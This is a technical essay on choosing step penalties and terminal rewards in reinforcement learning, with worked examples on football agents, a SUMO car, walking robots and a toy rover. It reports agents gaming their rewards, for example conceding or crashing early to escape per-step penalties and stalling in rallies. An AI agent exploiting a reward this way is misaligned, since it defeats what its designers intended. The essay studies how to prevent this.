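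A team can no longer reduce its losses by conceding early. The two teams' rewards still don't add up to zero (0.5 and −1, for example), but only the scoring team gains from a quick finish. But the new rule may make teams cautious late in the game. If a goalless game is worth 0, a goal scored three-quarters of the way to the limit is worth 0.25 to the scoring team and −1 to the other. An even chance of either is worth −0.375 on average, so evenly matched teams would do better to play for the draw.

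The commit message gives no reason for the change, which may have had more to do with how agents are rated than with own goals. ML-Agents rates its self-play agents by their results, and the same commit makes it count a final reward above zero as a win, below zero as a loss and exactly zero as a draw. With a penalty at every step, a goalless game would end on a small negative reward and count as a loss for both teams.

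The same commit added Strikers Vs. Goalie, a game for two strikers against one goalkeeper, which kept the per-step penalty. The strikers lose 0.001 per step and the goalkeeper gains 0.001. The documentation lists no penalty for a goal against the strikers, and presumably they have no goal to defend. If so, they can end the episode early only by scoring, so the step penalty gives them no incentive to lose quickly.

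In a later version of SoccerTwos, Unity calculates the winner's reward as 1 minus the elapsed steps divided by the step limit. Both numbers are integers in the code, and dividing a smaller integer by a larger one gives 0 in C#, so the winner would get the full reward of 1 no matter when it scored. This seems not to happen in ML-Agents 1.1.0. Zheng, in *poca SoccerTwos*, reports a mean reward of about −0.0463 over 100 agent episodes in that version. The rewards must then add up to about −4.63, which isn't possible if every episode gives 1, 0 or −1. The winner's time penalty is the most likely source of the fraction. Printing the reward for an early goal and a late one would show whether the time penalty works in a copy of this code.

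### What developers have reported

There is no solidly documented case here of an agent learning to concede points or score own goals because of a time penalty, and none of the football and Rocket League projects above reports one. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because developers don't often publish the reward settings that failed. Some of these games also don't penalize time, or don't end when a goal is scored.

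Agents in games that end at the first goal find crude shortcuts. When reward depended only on scoring and conceding, the walking robots in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* learned to win, rather than lose quickly, by rolling to the ball and knocking it into the goal with a leg.

Unity warns in its self-play documentation about the opposite incentive, to prolong the game. Designers may want to reward a football agent for kicking the ball, since it rarely scores by chance at first. But a goal ends the episode and with it the kicking rewards, so the agent may do best to kick the ball forever and avoid scoring. Unity suggests reducing the kicking reward during training until only winning and losing count.

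In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025), the agent learned to stall. It avoided all risk and played endless defensive rallies, so many matches reached the 750-step limit unfinished. The paper attributes this to weak penalties for long rallies and a reward that made defence the best policy. The changes made to fix it included stronger step penalties, a penalty for unfinished matches, rewards for shot-making and different rally probabilities. Matches that reached the limit were also decided by sets, then games, then points. The paper mentions no conceding after these changes, but because they were made together, we can't isolate the effect of the stronger step penalty.

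Raising the step penalty is a natural response to stalling, but it can cause the same problem as in the rally game. If a 750-step match between equal players were worth ±1, and either player could deliberately lose in 100 steps, the break-even penalty would be 1/650, or about 0.0015 per step. Any higher penalty would give both players a reason to lose on purpose.

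## Choosing the size of the penalty and of the terminal rewards

A step penalty puts a price on time. If W = L = 1, an agent that wins with probability p and takes T steps on average has an expected return of

2p − 1 − cT

With terminal rewards of ±1, an extra step lowers the expected return by c, and an extra percentage point of success raises it by 0.02. At c = 0.01, the agent will give up to half a percentage point of its chance of winning to save one step. In general, it will give up to c/(W + L) of winning probability per step saved. This exchange rate is easier to judge than c itself. In the example above, the agent would accept losing half its games to save 100 steps in each, a trade few designers would agree to.

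### Careful, fast and forfeit

*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) describes a game with two known policies. The careful one always wins, in 100 moves. The fast one takes 10 moves on average but wins only 60% of its games. We can add a third policy that forfeits in one move.

| Policy | Return | At c = 0.005 | At c = 0.05 | At c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 − 100c | 0.5 | −4 | −19 |
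| Fast | 0.2 − 10c | 0.15 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Forfeit | −1 − c | −1.005 | −1.05 | −1.2 |

The careful policy is best when c is below 0.8/90, or about 0.0089. The fast policy is best between that value and 1.2/9, or about 0.133, and above that forfeiting is best.

In the middle range, the agent never loses on purpose, but it loses four games in ten that it could have won, which a designer who checks only for forfeiting would miss.

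A designer who didn't know about the fast policy would compare the other two and get a break-even penalty of 2/99, or about 0.02, when the true figure is more than six times higher. Overlooking a policy can only make the estimate too low, which is the safe direction. But a learner that hasn't found the fast policy is choosing between the same two policies, so at c = 0.05 it would do better to forfeit.

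### Games played one after another

So far we have considered each game separately. Now suppose the agent plays as many games as it can in 1,000 moves. The careful policy plays 10 games and wins them all, for a total of 10. The fast policy plays 100 games, wins 60 and loses 40, for a total of 20. The *average reward*, or *gain*, is the reward per step over many episodes. It is 0.02 for the fast policy and 0.01 for the careful policy.

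Conceding a game partway through can also raise the average. Suppose a patience player can tell after ten moves whether a deal is good. Seven deals in ten are good, and the player wins them in ten more moves. The player wins 60% of the other deals, each of which takes 90 more moves. The player can also concede in one move and deal again.

| | Play out bad deals | Concede bad deals |
|---|---|---|
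| Games won | 88% | 70% |
| Moves per game | 44 | 17.3 |
| Return per game | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Average reward per move | 0.0173 | 0.0231 |

Conceding lowers the return per game by almost half but raises the average reward by a third. People trying to finish a video game in record time do much the same when they restart after a bad opening.

Whether a quick loss is a fault depends on what the games are for. A player who abandons bad deals is using time well if the games are interchangeable and time is scarce, but is giving up winnable games if each one matters. A courier company that cares about the number of parcels delivered per day might accept abandoning difficult deliveries, but a customer waiting for a particular parcel wouldn't.

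The argument from average reward is also limited, because it assumes that a new game starts at once. In the patience example, conceding no longer improves the average reward if shuffling and dealing take about as long as 12 moves. The assumption holds for a simulator that resets instantly, but not for a robot that has fallen down the stairs, because somebody has to pick it up and perhaps repair it.

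The argument also never justifies forfeiting from the start. An agent that does so averages −L/t per step, where t is the number of steps a forfeited game takes. If no other policy ends sooner and no ending is worse than −L, every other policy does at least as well, because it loses at most L per game and takes at least as long. At c = 0.2, the agent in the three-policy game forfeits every time and averages −1 per move, which is a fault on either view.

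### The right price for a step

If the goal is to maximise average reward, the one correct step penalty c is ρ (rho), the highest average reward that any policy can reach. By definition, no policy's return before penalties is more than ρ times its episode length, so when c = ρ, every policy's return after penalties is zero or less. Only the policies with the highest average reward reach zero, so an ordinary learning algorithm that maximises the return of each episode finds one of them.

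In the three-policy game, ρ is 0.02. At c = 0.02, the careful policy returns −1, the fast policy 0 and the forfeit policy −1.02. This penalty equals what the agent could have earned by spending the step on another game. A higher penalty can make the agent too hasty even if the designer cares only about average reward, so that goal doesn't justify an arbitrary penalty.

If ρ is zero or more, any penalty up to ρ also gives the agent no incentive to forfeit from the start, because the best policy returns at least zero and forfeiting returns less than zero. The agent may still concede bad positions later, as the patience player does.

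Many designers adjust the discount factor instead. Uribe, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Discount and speed/execution tradeoffs in Markov Decision Process games*, show that this isn't guaranteed to find the best compromise between speed and winning. A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose an agent can choose between these policies, and the length of an erratic game has no bearing on who wins it:

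| Policy | Games won | Length | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | Always 10 moves | 0.060 |
| Erratic | 80% | 1 move or 21, equally often | 0.055 |
| Slow | 100% | Always 30 moves | 0.033 |

The steady policy has the highest average reward. Its discounted return is higher than the slow policy's only if γ is below about 0.975, and higher than the erratic policy's only if γ is above about 0.980, so no discount factor makes it higher than both. With a step penalty of 0.06 and no discounting, the steady policy has a return of 0, the erratic policy −0.06 and the slow policy −0.8.

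### Optimal nudging

The difficulty is that nobody knows ρ before training. Uribe Muriel and colleagues find it by adjusting the step penalty between rounds of training, a method they call optimal nudging. It works like this:

1. Choose a state to which every policy keeps returning, such as the start of a new game. Treat each return to it as the end of an episode.
2. Find a number D that no policy's expected return, positive or negative, can exceed before penalties. In a game worth ±1, D is 1. The method assumes that some policy has a positive average reward, so ρ lies between 0 and D.
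3. Pick a trial penalty in that range.
4. Train the agent with this penalty, using any standard algorithm, until it has found the best policy and that policy's return from the start state.
5. If the return is zero, stop, because the trial penalty equals ρ. If it is positive, the penalty is below ρ, and if it is negative, the penalty is above ρ. Narrow the range accordingly and go back to step 3.
6. Stop early if two rounds in a row produce the same policy, once with a positive return and once with a negative one. That policy has the highest average reward.

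The early stop works because a policy's return is a linear function of the penalty. A policy that is best at two penalties is therefore best at every penalty between them, including the one at which its return is zero.

The three-policy game is small enough to work through by hand. The simplest way to pick each trial penalty is to take the midpoint of the remaining range, then use only the sign of the result to decide which half to keep.

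| Round | Trial penalty | Best policy | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Forfeit | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Forfeit | −1.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | Fast | −1.05 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | Fast | −0.425 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | Fast | −0.1125 |
| 6 | 0.015625 | Fast | 0.04375 |

The sign changes between rounds 5 and 6 but the policy stays the same, so the fast policy is the answer. In the first two rounds, the agent learns to forfeit, which is harmless unless someone deploys it.

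Optimal nudging narrows the range faster because it also uses the size of the return. It represents each policy as a point on a graph whose coordinates, in a game worth ±1, are wins per step, p/T, and losses per step, (1 − p)/T. The careful policy is at (0.01, 0), the fast one at (0.06, 0.04) and the forfeit at (0, 1). The average reward is wins per step minus losses per step, so policies with the same average reward lie on a line, and the lines for different averages are parallel. Each round of training rules out part of the graph.

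Ordinary algebra gives the same result. In an example by Uribe Muriel and colleagues with D = 1, a trial penalty of 0.25 leads to a best return of 1/3.

- No policy returns more than 1/3 after penalties, so none returns more than 1/3 + T/4 before them. Dividing by T gives an average reward of at most 1/4 + 1/(3T). An episode takes at least one step, so ρ is at most 7/12, or about 0.583.
- The policy that the agent found does return 1/3 + T/4 before penalties. That can't exceed 1, so its episodes last at most 8/3 steps on average. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.375, and so is ρ.

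One round has narrowed the range from 1 to about 0.21. The method picks each trial penalty so that the widest range that could remain afterwards, whatever the sign of the result, is as narrow as possible. In the worst case each round still cuts the range at least in half, so ten rounds are enough to narrow it from 1 to below 0.001. (Anyone who implements the method should start the third corner of the search triangle at (D, 0), as the paper's derivation does. The algorithm's listing has (0, D), which looks like a misprint.)

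Uribe Muriel and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the first, an agent controls access to ten servers and accepts or rejects customers who pay different amounts. They compared optimal nudging with R-learning, an older method that continually revises its estimate of the average reward. After tuning, R-learning did about as well as optimal nudging, whose policy differed from the best one in a single state. With an accurate D, the penalty came close to ρ after about four rounds. Setting D ten times too high added about three rounds.

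The second set consisted of small random problems with only one possible policy each, so the task was to calculate that policy's average reward. Optimal nudging needed up to 38 times as many passes over the states as the older method it was compared with. When it kept its estimates between rounds and used the early stop, it needed from a third to about six times as many passes as the older method.

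In the third task, an agent followed a moving target around a grid and received a larger penalty the further it moved. Optimal nudging found the best policy in all ten runs, while R-learning failed to find it in about half.

These are good results for a method of maximising average reward, but none of the tasks is a game that the agent can win or lose, so we can't tell from them how well the method works when an agent has learned to quit. Each round is also a separate training run, which would take a lot of compute for a large system.

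A simpler procedure is to train without a penalty, measure the agent's average reward, use that average as the next penalty, and repeat. In the three-policy game, training at c = 0 finds the careful policy, which averages 0.01. Training at c = 0.01 finds the fast policy, which averages 0.02. At c = 0.02 the fast policy's return is zero, so the search ends. If each round finds the best policy, the penalty approaches ρ from below and never gets high enough to make forfeiting from the start the best choice.

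### How large the loss has to be

If every game matters by itself, the aim is to keep the agent from giving up. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the smallest L that does this without discounting:

L > c(T − t)/p − W

At c = 0.01, L must be above 2.25 for the skilled warehouse robot, which delivers 60% of its crates and saves 195 steps by dropping one. If dropping the crate saved 995 steps, L would have to be above 15.6. For the beginner, which delivers 5% of its crates and saves 295 steps, L must be above 58. Longer tasks and less skilled agents require a larger L, so a value copied from another project is a poor guide.

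Multiplying c, W and L by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. If there is no discounting and every episode ends in a win or a loss, only the ratio of W + L to c matters. Raising L from 1 to 2.25 at c = 0.01 then has the same effect as leaving L at 1 and lowering c to about 0.006.

That equivalence breaks down if the agent can also do nothing. Suppose the warehouse robot can stand still until a time limit of 200 steps, which brings no terminal reward. At c = 0.01, the options are

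carry the crate: 0.6 − 0.4L − 2

drop it at once: −L − 0.05

stand still: −2

Carrying beats dropping only if L is above 2.25 and beats standing still only if L is below 1.5, so no value of L makes the robot carry the crate. Lowering c to 0.005 with L = 1 makes the robot carry it, because carrying then returns −0.8, dropping −1.025 and standing still −1. When an agent gives up, a designer should therefore try a lower c before a higher L.

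With discounting, an L above c/(1 − γ) is enough to rule out forfeiting, as shown earlier. Discounting also makes the agent hurry. Delaying a certain win by one step reduces the return by c for the extra step and by (1 − γ)W because the win is discounted for one more step, with both reductions scaled by the same factor. If W = L, the condition L > c/(1 − γ) is the same as c < (1 − γ)W, so a step penalty that meets it always does less to hurry a winning agent than the discount factor does. The penalty may still help the agent explore early in training, but a designer who added it mainly for speed could probably do without it.

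Raising L doesn't avoid this if the designer wants to keep the exchange rate between time and success, c/(W + L), constant. The step penalty c then has to rise with L, which also raises the threshold c/(1 − γ). If the exchange rate is at least 1 − γ, L stays below the threshold no matter how large L is.

### A car that learned to crash

A terminal loss can be far from the right size, as a case from the traffic simulator SUMO shows. The project page *Reward Redesign* describes an attempt to train an automated car to keep a steady speed and distance on a ring road. The reward at each step is a penalty for errors in speed and spacing and for strong acceleration, so it is never above zero. A better driver incurs less of this penalty, so it isn't strictly a step penalty, but it gives the same incentive to end the episode.

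At first, safety checks in the simulator, SUMO, corrected the car's commands in 99.1% of steps, and the agent learned to accelerate all the time and leave the braking to SUMO. The project then switched these checks off and added a penalty of 1 for a collision. The reward was about −0.5 per step, or about −2,500 over an episode of 5,000 steps. Crashing at step 100 avoided roughly 2,400 of that loss and added a penalty of only 1, so the car learned to crash early, according to *Reward Redesign*.

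How large should the collision penalty have been? For a driver who could otherwise finish the episode at −0.5 per step, it depends on the discount factor, which the page doesn't give:

| Discount factor | Penalties from driving for 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | About 497 |
| None | 2,500 |

A collision penalty would have to exceed roughly these amounts to deter a crash at the start, and a worse driver needs a larger penalty. In the page's four-vehicle example, the worst possible cost is about 8.76 per step, or 43,800 over the whole episode without discounting.

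*Reward Redesign* concludes that no fixed collision penalty can robustly solve the problem, because the size needed depends on the episode length and the reward scale. This is a good reason not to copy a penalty from one setup to another, but a fixed value can work for a given reward scale and discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a collision penalty above 876 would make crashing worse than any other way of driving, however long the episode. That penalty would also be well over a thousand times the usual reward for a step. The project instead rescaled its rewards to between 0 and 1.

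The arithmetic shows that this reward favoured an early crash, but it's less certain that the reward caused the crashes. The project's emergency braking looked only a tenth of a second ahead, which is the page's first explanation for the collisions. The proposed fix also keeps SUMO's safety checks on, so a drop in crashes wouldn't by itself show that the new reward was responsible. The most direct test would have been to compare crash counts under different collision penalties, but the page doesn't give them.

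### What a very large loss does to learning

A large L discourages the agent from taking risks as well as from forfeiting. In the three-policy game, the careful policy is best up to a penalty of 0.4(W + L)/90. Increasing L from 1 to 10 raises this limit from 0.0089 to 0.049, so a penalty that used to make the agent hurry no longer does. If the agent can also stall, as the warehouse robot can, it may do that instead of attempting the task.

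A large L also makes small differences in return harder to learn. The standard deviation of the terminal reward is (W + L)√(p(1 − p)). Raising L from 1 to 100 while W stays at 1 makes this about 50 times as large, but saving ten steps still adds only 10c to the return. The number of episodes needed to detect such a difference by averaging returns grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it rises about 2,550-fold. Algorithms that estimate values state by state can reduce this noise, and the actual slowdown will vary. Still, an agent with a very large L is likely to learn to avoid losing long before it learns to finish quickly.

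The designer should also check whether the training code clips rewards. Some code limits every reward to between −1 and 1. A penalty of 100 for losing then becomes 1, while a step penalty of 0.01 is unchanged, so the agent trains with the small penalty for losing that the designer meant to avoid.

### A procedure for choosing c, W and L

Suppose a designer wants a walking robot to cross a field of rubble. An episode ends when the robot reaches the far side or falls, and each crossing matters by itself. The learning algorithm uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9999.

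Training first without a step penalty gives estimates of p and T that the penalty hasn't distorted. Here the robot crosses successfully in 90% of runs and takes 300 steps on average, so p = 0.9 and T = 300.

The designer has to decide how much success probability a step is worth. In this case, the designer would accept one more fall per hundred runs to save 50 steps per run, so each step is worth 0.01/50, or 0.0002.

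With W and L set to 1, the total reduction in return per step is 0.0002 × 2 = 0.0004. Discounting already accounts for up to (1 − γ)W = 0.0001, leaving a step penalty of c = 0.0003. If discounting had accounted for the whole reduction, no step penalty would be needed.

The designer checks whether L, the penalty for falling, is above c/(1 − γ), where c is the step penalty. Here the threshold is 3 and L is 1, so the robot could have a reason to fall on purpose. If L were above the threshold, the designer could skip the next step of the procedure. Raising L won't help if the exchange rate between the two penalties stays the same, because c then rises in proportion. At this rate c is 0.00015 times L, and 0.00015 is more than 1 − γ, so the threshold stays above L.

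**Calculate the break-even penalty where giving up is most tempting.** The discounted formula, with a fall that takes no time, gives these figures:

| Situation | Chance of success | Steps to go | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled robot at the start | 90% | 300 | 0.0060 |
| Skilled robot after a bad stumble | 30% | 200 | 0.0031 |
| Robot early in training | 20% | 350 | 0.0012 |
| Beginner | 2% | 400 | 0.0002 |

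A step penalty of 0.0003 is a tenth of the break-even value after a stumble, but it is too high for the beginner, at 1.5 times the break-even value.

**Changing the timing or size of c is a better first step than changing L.** The designer leaves the penalty out until the robot succeeds in 20% of its runs, by which point the break-even value is four times the penalty. If the code made this difficult, using c = 0.0001 throughout would also be safe. An L of about 1.7 would be just enough while the robot was a beginner, but it would make the robot more cautious once it was skilled.

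**Comparing the result with the run that had no penalty helps show whether the penalty is too high.** Suppose crossings now take 220 steps instead of 300. At the chosen exchange rate, the 80 steps saved are worth at most 1.6 percentage points of success. If the success rate has dropped from 90% to 89%, the trade is one the designer wanted. If it has dropped to 80%, the penalty is too high or something else has gone wrong in training.

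## Removing the penalty or replacing it

Sometimes no step penalty is both large enough to make a skilled agent hurry and small enough to keep an unskilled one from losing quickly on purpose. The designer can then leave time out of the reward or penalize it in another way. One small game is enough to compare these options.

A rover gets a reward of 1 for reaching a dock. The short route takes 20 steps but passes through a gate, and when the gate is closed the rover has to take a 60-step route instead. Two steps from the start there is a ravine, and driving into it ends the episode with a reward of −1. The battery lasts 100 steps, and letting it run flat also counts as a loss, with a reward of −1. The rover can see the gate and its own battery gauge.

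With a step penalty of c = 0.05 and no discounting, the returns are

short route: 1 − 1 = 0

long route: 1 − 3 = −2

ravine: −1 − 0.1 = −1.1

flat battery: −1 − 5 = −6

So the rover drives to the dock if the gate is open and into the ravine if it is closed. A better reward would rank the short route first, the long route second and the ravine last.

### Leaving time out

Without the penalty, both routes return 1 and both losses return −1. This removes the rover's incentive to drive into the ravine, but also its incentive to take the short route when the gate is open.

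The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard beginners' environment, has no step penalty. The player gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole. An episode stops after 100 steps on the small map and 200 on the large one. Without discounting, the player has to reach the goal within that limit but gains nothing by reaching it sooner.

Removing the penalty is a good choice if any success before the deadline will do. The rover's battery already sets a deadline, and the designer may not care whether the rover docks with 80 steps of charge left or 40.

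### Discounting alone

With no penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, the short route returns 0.83, the long route 0.55, the flat battery −0.37 and the ravine −0.99. This is the order the designer wants. Every win has a positive return and every loss a negative one, so even a late win beats a loss. A risky attempt also beats forfeiting, because discounting makes a later loss count for less. A rover that can't win will drive around until its battery is flat, which may waste training time.

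The strength of the incentive depends on γ. At γ = 0.999 the two routes return 0.98 and 0.94, so the short route is ahead by only 0.04, compared with 0.27 at γ = 0.99. As the steady and erratic policies showed, sometimes no discount factor gives the highest return to the policy with the best average reward.

Discounting can also make an agent take too many risks. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies robots that have to avoid traps such as staircases and steep slopes. Their first priority is to reach the goal, and their second is to save time. The paper shows that with a penalty for each action and no discounting, the best plan is guaranteed to reach the goal if any plan can. With discounting, this is not guaranteed, whether the robot receives a penalty for each action or a reward at the goal.

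The guarantee depends on the penalties continuing after the robot is trapped. A robot stuck at the bottom of a staircase accumulates penalties without limit, which is worse than any route to the goal. The rover seems to show the opposite because the ravine ends the episode, which stops the penalties.

Discounting limits the trapped robot's total to c/(1 − γ), so a trap can be worth risking. Suppose the rover can choose between the safe 60-step route and a 20-step shortcut that may lead into such a trap. At γ = 0.99, it should take the shortcut if the chance of success is above 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. This threshold is the same for action penalties as for a goal reward with no penalty for the trap. With a goal reward of +1, if the shortcut instead fails by ending the episode with a reward of −1 on step 20, the chance of success must be above 83%.

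### Charging only the successful runs

A *success-only time charge* reduces the reward for success as time passes and leaves the reward for failure alone. Many of the small grid worlds in MiniGrid, a library from the Farama Foundation, use one. In Lava Gap, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and it receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. With a maximum of 100 steps, this would give the rover 0.82 for the short route, 0.46 for the long one and 0 for either loss. A win on the very last step still pays 0.1, so every win beats every loss. Farama Foundation's *FourRooms*, a three-dimensional maze, has a milder charge, with 0.2 in place of 0.9. There the two routes would pay 0.96 and 0.88. Unity's revised football reward is of the same type.

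In general, a win after T steps pays W − cT and a loss pays −L. For an agent that wins with probability p, where T is now the average length of a successful run,

playing on: p(W − cT) − (1 − p)L

forfeiting: −L

The first minus the second is p(W + L − cT), which is positive as long as cT is below W + L, however small p is. This is a big advantage over a step penalty. The walking robot's break-even step penalty was thirty times lower for a beginner than for a skilled robot, largely because the beginner rarely succeeded. If no episode can last longer than N steps, any success-only charge c below (W + L)/N is safe for both beginners and experts.

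An agent whose step penalty applies only when it succeeds can still be too hasty. With MiniGrid's rewards, the rover earns more on average from a 20-step shortcut than from the safe long route if the shortcut succeeds more than 56% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for failing, that threshold rises to 80%. A designer who wants a careful agent should therefore combine the step penalty with a penalty for failing. Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, another MiniGrid environment, subtracts a large penalty for a collision, which also ends the episode.

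There is also a small technical problem in Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, which uses the same formula as Lava Gap. The agent observes its direction, an image and the text of its mission, but not how many steps it has taken. Reaching the goal from a given square earns less reward later in the episode, but the square looks the same early and late. The agent can therefore learn an average value for the square, but can't adjust it for the time remaining.

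### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extra rewards are safe to add in any task. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which usually expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. Any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, could make a worse policy optimal, and the designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out. In a maze, for example, knowing that there is only one exit is enough to show that a step penalty is safe.

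The theorem works because the potentials cancel. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it again on the next step. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The second term is the same for every policy, but the first depends on how and when the episode ends, so it can change which policy is best unless every terminal state has zero potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) states this condition and credits it to *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017).

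This condition is easy to miss. Suppose the designer bases the potential on straight-line distance to the dock, and the ravine is close to the dock. The start has a potential of 0, the ravine 8 and the dock 10. At γ = 0.99, the long route now returns 6.02 and the ravine 6.85, so the rover drives into the ravine when the gate is closed. Setting the potentials of the ravine and the dock to zero removes the problem.

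Shaping rewards that aren't differences in potential can cause other problems, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping bugs to them. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat describe a simulated mouse that receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from some cheese. After a few runs, the mouse tends to get stuck in dead ends near the cheese, because backing out means moving to squares with larger penalties.

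If the rover has a correct potential of −0.01 for each step left to the dock and there is no discounting, the potential starts at −0.2 with the gate open. This adds exactly 0.2 to every episode's return, so both routes return 1.2 and both losses return −0.8. As with no time incentive, the rover has no reason to forfeit or hurry, but it gets feedback, because each step towards the dock earns 0.01.

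Potentials can still mislead a learner at first. If the rover is 21 steps from the dock when it drives into the ravine, the last step earns 0.21 from shaping. The loss of 1 outweighs this, but in a game that gives 0 for failing, the ravine would look attractive until the agent learned better. If a game gives 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, and value estimates start at zero, the potentials must lie between 0 and 1 to meet Müller and Kudenko's bounds. Reaching the goal then raises the agent's estimate on the first visit, and any other ending lowers it.

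Even perfect potentials don't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each square as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent soon found good routes when its initial estimates were zero, but when they were 1 or −1, it still hadn't settled after 100,000 steps.

### The step penalty as a constant potential

Let every non-terminal state have the same potential, c/(1 − γ), and every terminal state a potential of zero. An ordinary step then earns

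γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c

which is a step penalty. The last step earns

0 − c/(1 − γ) = −c/(1 − γ)

so the agent receives a much larger penalty at the end. The discounted total for an episode of T steps is

−c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻²) − γᵀ⁻¹c/(1 − γ) = −c/(1 − γ)

and T has dropped out. An episode that ends after two steps incurs the same total as one that goes on for ever. The penalty therefore no longer rewards a quick loss, but it doesn't reward a quick win either.

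If the designer forgets to set the terminal potentials to zero, the last step earns −c like all the others. The result is an ordinary step penalty, with the risk that Müller and Kudenko point out for any constant added to every reward.

To keep the incentive for speed, the designer can apply the final charge to losses only. For the rover with c = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, c/(1 − γ) is 5, and the three versions give these returns:

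| Outcome | Step penalty alone | Final charge at every ending | Final charge on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −0.08 | −4.17 | −0.08 |
| Long route | −1.71 | −4.45 | −1.71 |
| Ravine | −1.09 | −5.99 | −5.99 |
| Flat battery | −3.54 | −5.37 | −5.37 |

With the step penalty alone, the ravine has a higher return than the long route. Adding a terminal penalty to every episode makes each return 5 lower than under discounting alone, so the short route's return exceeds the long route's by only 0.27. If the terminal penalty applies only to losses, that difference is 1.63, and the ravine has the lowest return.

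(Code that already applies c on the last step should add γc/(1 − γ) for a loss, which is 4.95 here, to avoid charging for that step twice.)

This works for any c because a losing run always incurs a total time charge of c/(1 − γ), the most any run can incur, so forfeiting never reduces the charge. The final charge effectively raises L by the threshold that L previously had to exceed to rule out forfeiting. A designer could instead choose a larger L by hand, but would have to recalculate it whenever c or γ changed.

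### Charging a loss for unused time

If every episode ends within N steps and there is no discounting, the matching potential is c times the number of steps left. Each step then costs c, and an episode that ends at step T incurs an extra charge of c(N − T) for the steps it didn't use. Applied to losses only, this gives

win at step T: W − cT

loss at any step: −L − cN

The rover gets 0 for the short route, −2 for the long one and −6 for either loss. If it drives into the ravine on step 2, it gets a penalty of 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 for the 98 steps it skipped. For an agent that wins with probability p in T steps on average, playing on has an expected return p(W + L + c(N − T)) higher than forfeiting. This difference is positive for any c and any p above zero.

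If a step penalty is combined with a charge for unused time on failures, adding cN to every episode's total makes a loss worth −L and a win worth W + cN − cT, without changing how episodes rank. The combination is therefore equivalent to a larger prize with a time charge only on successes. MiniGrid's reward, for example, is equivalent to a prize of 0.1, a step penalty of 0.9/N and a charge for unused time on failures. In practice, the step penalty gives the agent feedback at every step, while MiniGrid's agent receives no reward until it succeeds.

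Penalizing losses for unused time also limits how much risk the agent will take. At c = 0.05 without this penalty, a 20-step shortcut with any chance of success beats the safe long route. With the penalty, the shortcut must succeed more than two-thirds of the time. A higher c lowers that threshold, but never below one half.

Designers have to list every ending that should count as a loss. If the rover can end an episode by switching itself off and the code doesn't count this as a loss, it can switch off to avoid both the remaining step penalties and the terminal penalty. A draw that the agent can bring about early needs the terminal penalty too. This penalty can be large compared with the other rewards, so the earlier cautions about noise and reward clipping apply.

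### What the penalty does for learning

Removing a step penalty may also make exploration harder. Suppose a robot has to press the right one of two buttons 20 times in a row, and a wrong press sends it back to the beginning. If the only reward comes at the end and the robot's value estimates start at zero, it needs about 2.1 million random presses on average to finish the sequence. Each additional press in the sequence roughly doubles that number.

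Earlier work had concluded that a learner with no prior knowledge could need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a simple change in the reward or in the initial estimates avoids this. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, specify that the change in the reward is to penalise each action.

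*Exploration with and without a Map*, by Koenig and Simmons, gives the size of the improvement for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a value estimate for each action in each state. With a reward of −1 per action and estimates that start at zero, the number of steps Q-learning takes to first reach a goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Doubling the number of states makes the worst case about eight times as long.

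No method that starts without knowledge of the task has a worst case that grows more slowly than the cube of the number of states. In one set of n states, any such method can need n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. On other tasks, a method can save many steps by building a map of where each action leads. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that builds such a map needs at most 3,974.

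These results assume that every state is reachable from every other and that actions have predictable effects. The rover game breaks the first assumption, because the rover can't get out of the ravine. So the cubic bound doesn't show that a step penalty would help the rover find the dock before it learned to drive into the ravine.

A designer can also get the exploration without the penalty by raising the initial estimates. Matignon and colleagues compare the initial estimate with r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward for an ordinary step.

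- If the initial estimate is higher, the agent explores systematically, like the corridor robot with a step penalty.
- If the two are equal, the agent wanders at random.
- If the initial estimate is lower, familiar places look better and the agent goes round in circles.

With a step reward of r = −1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that never finishes the episode gets a return of −10. Initial value estimates of zero are therefore optimistic, and the agent explores systematically because the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. With no step reward, the return from never finishing is zero, so the same estimates are no longer optimistic and the agent wanders. Starting the estimates slightly above zero restores the systematic search.

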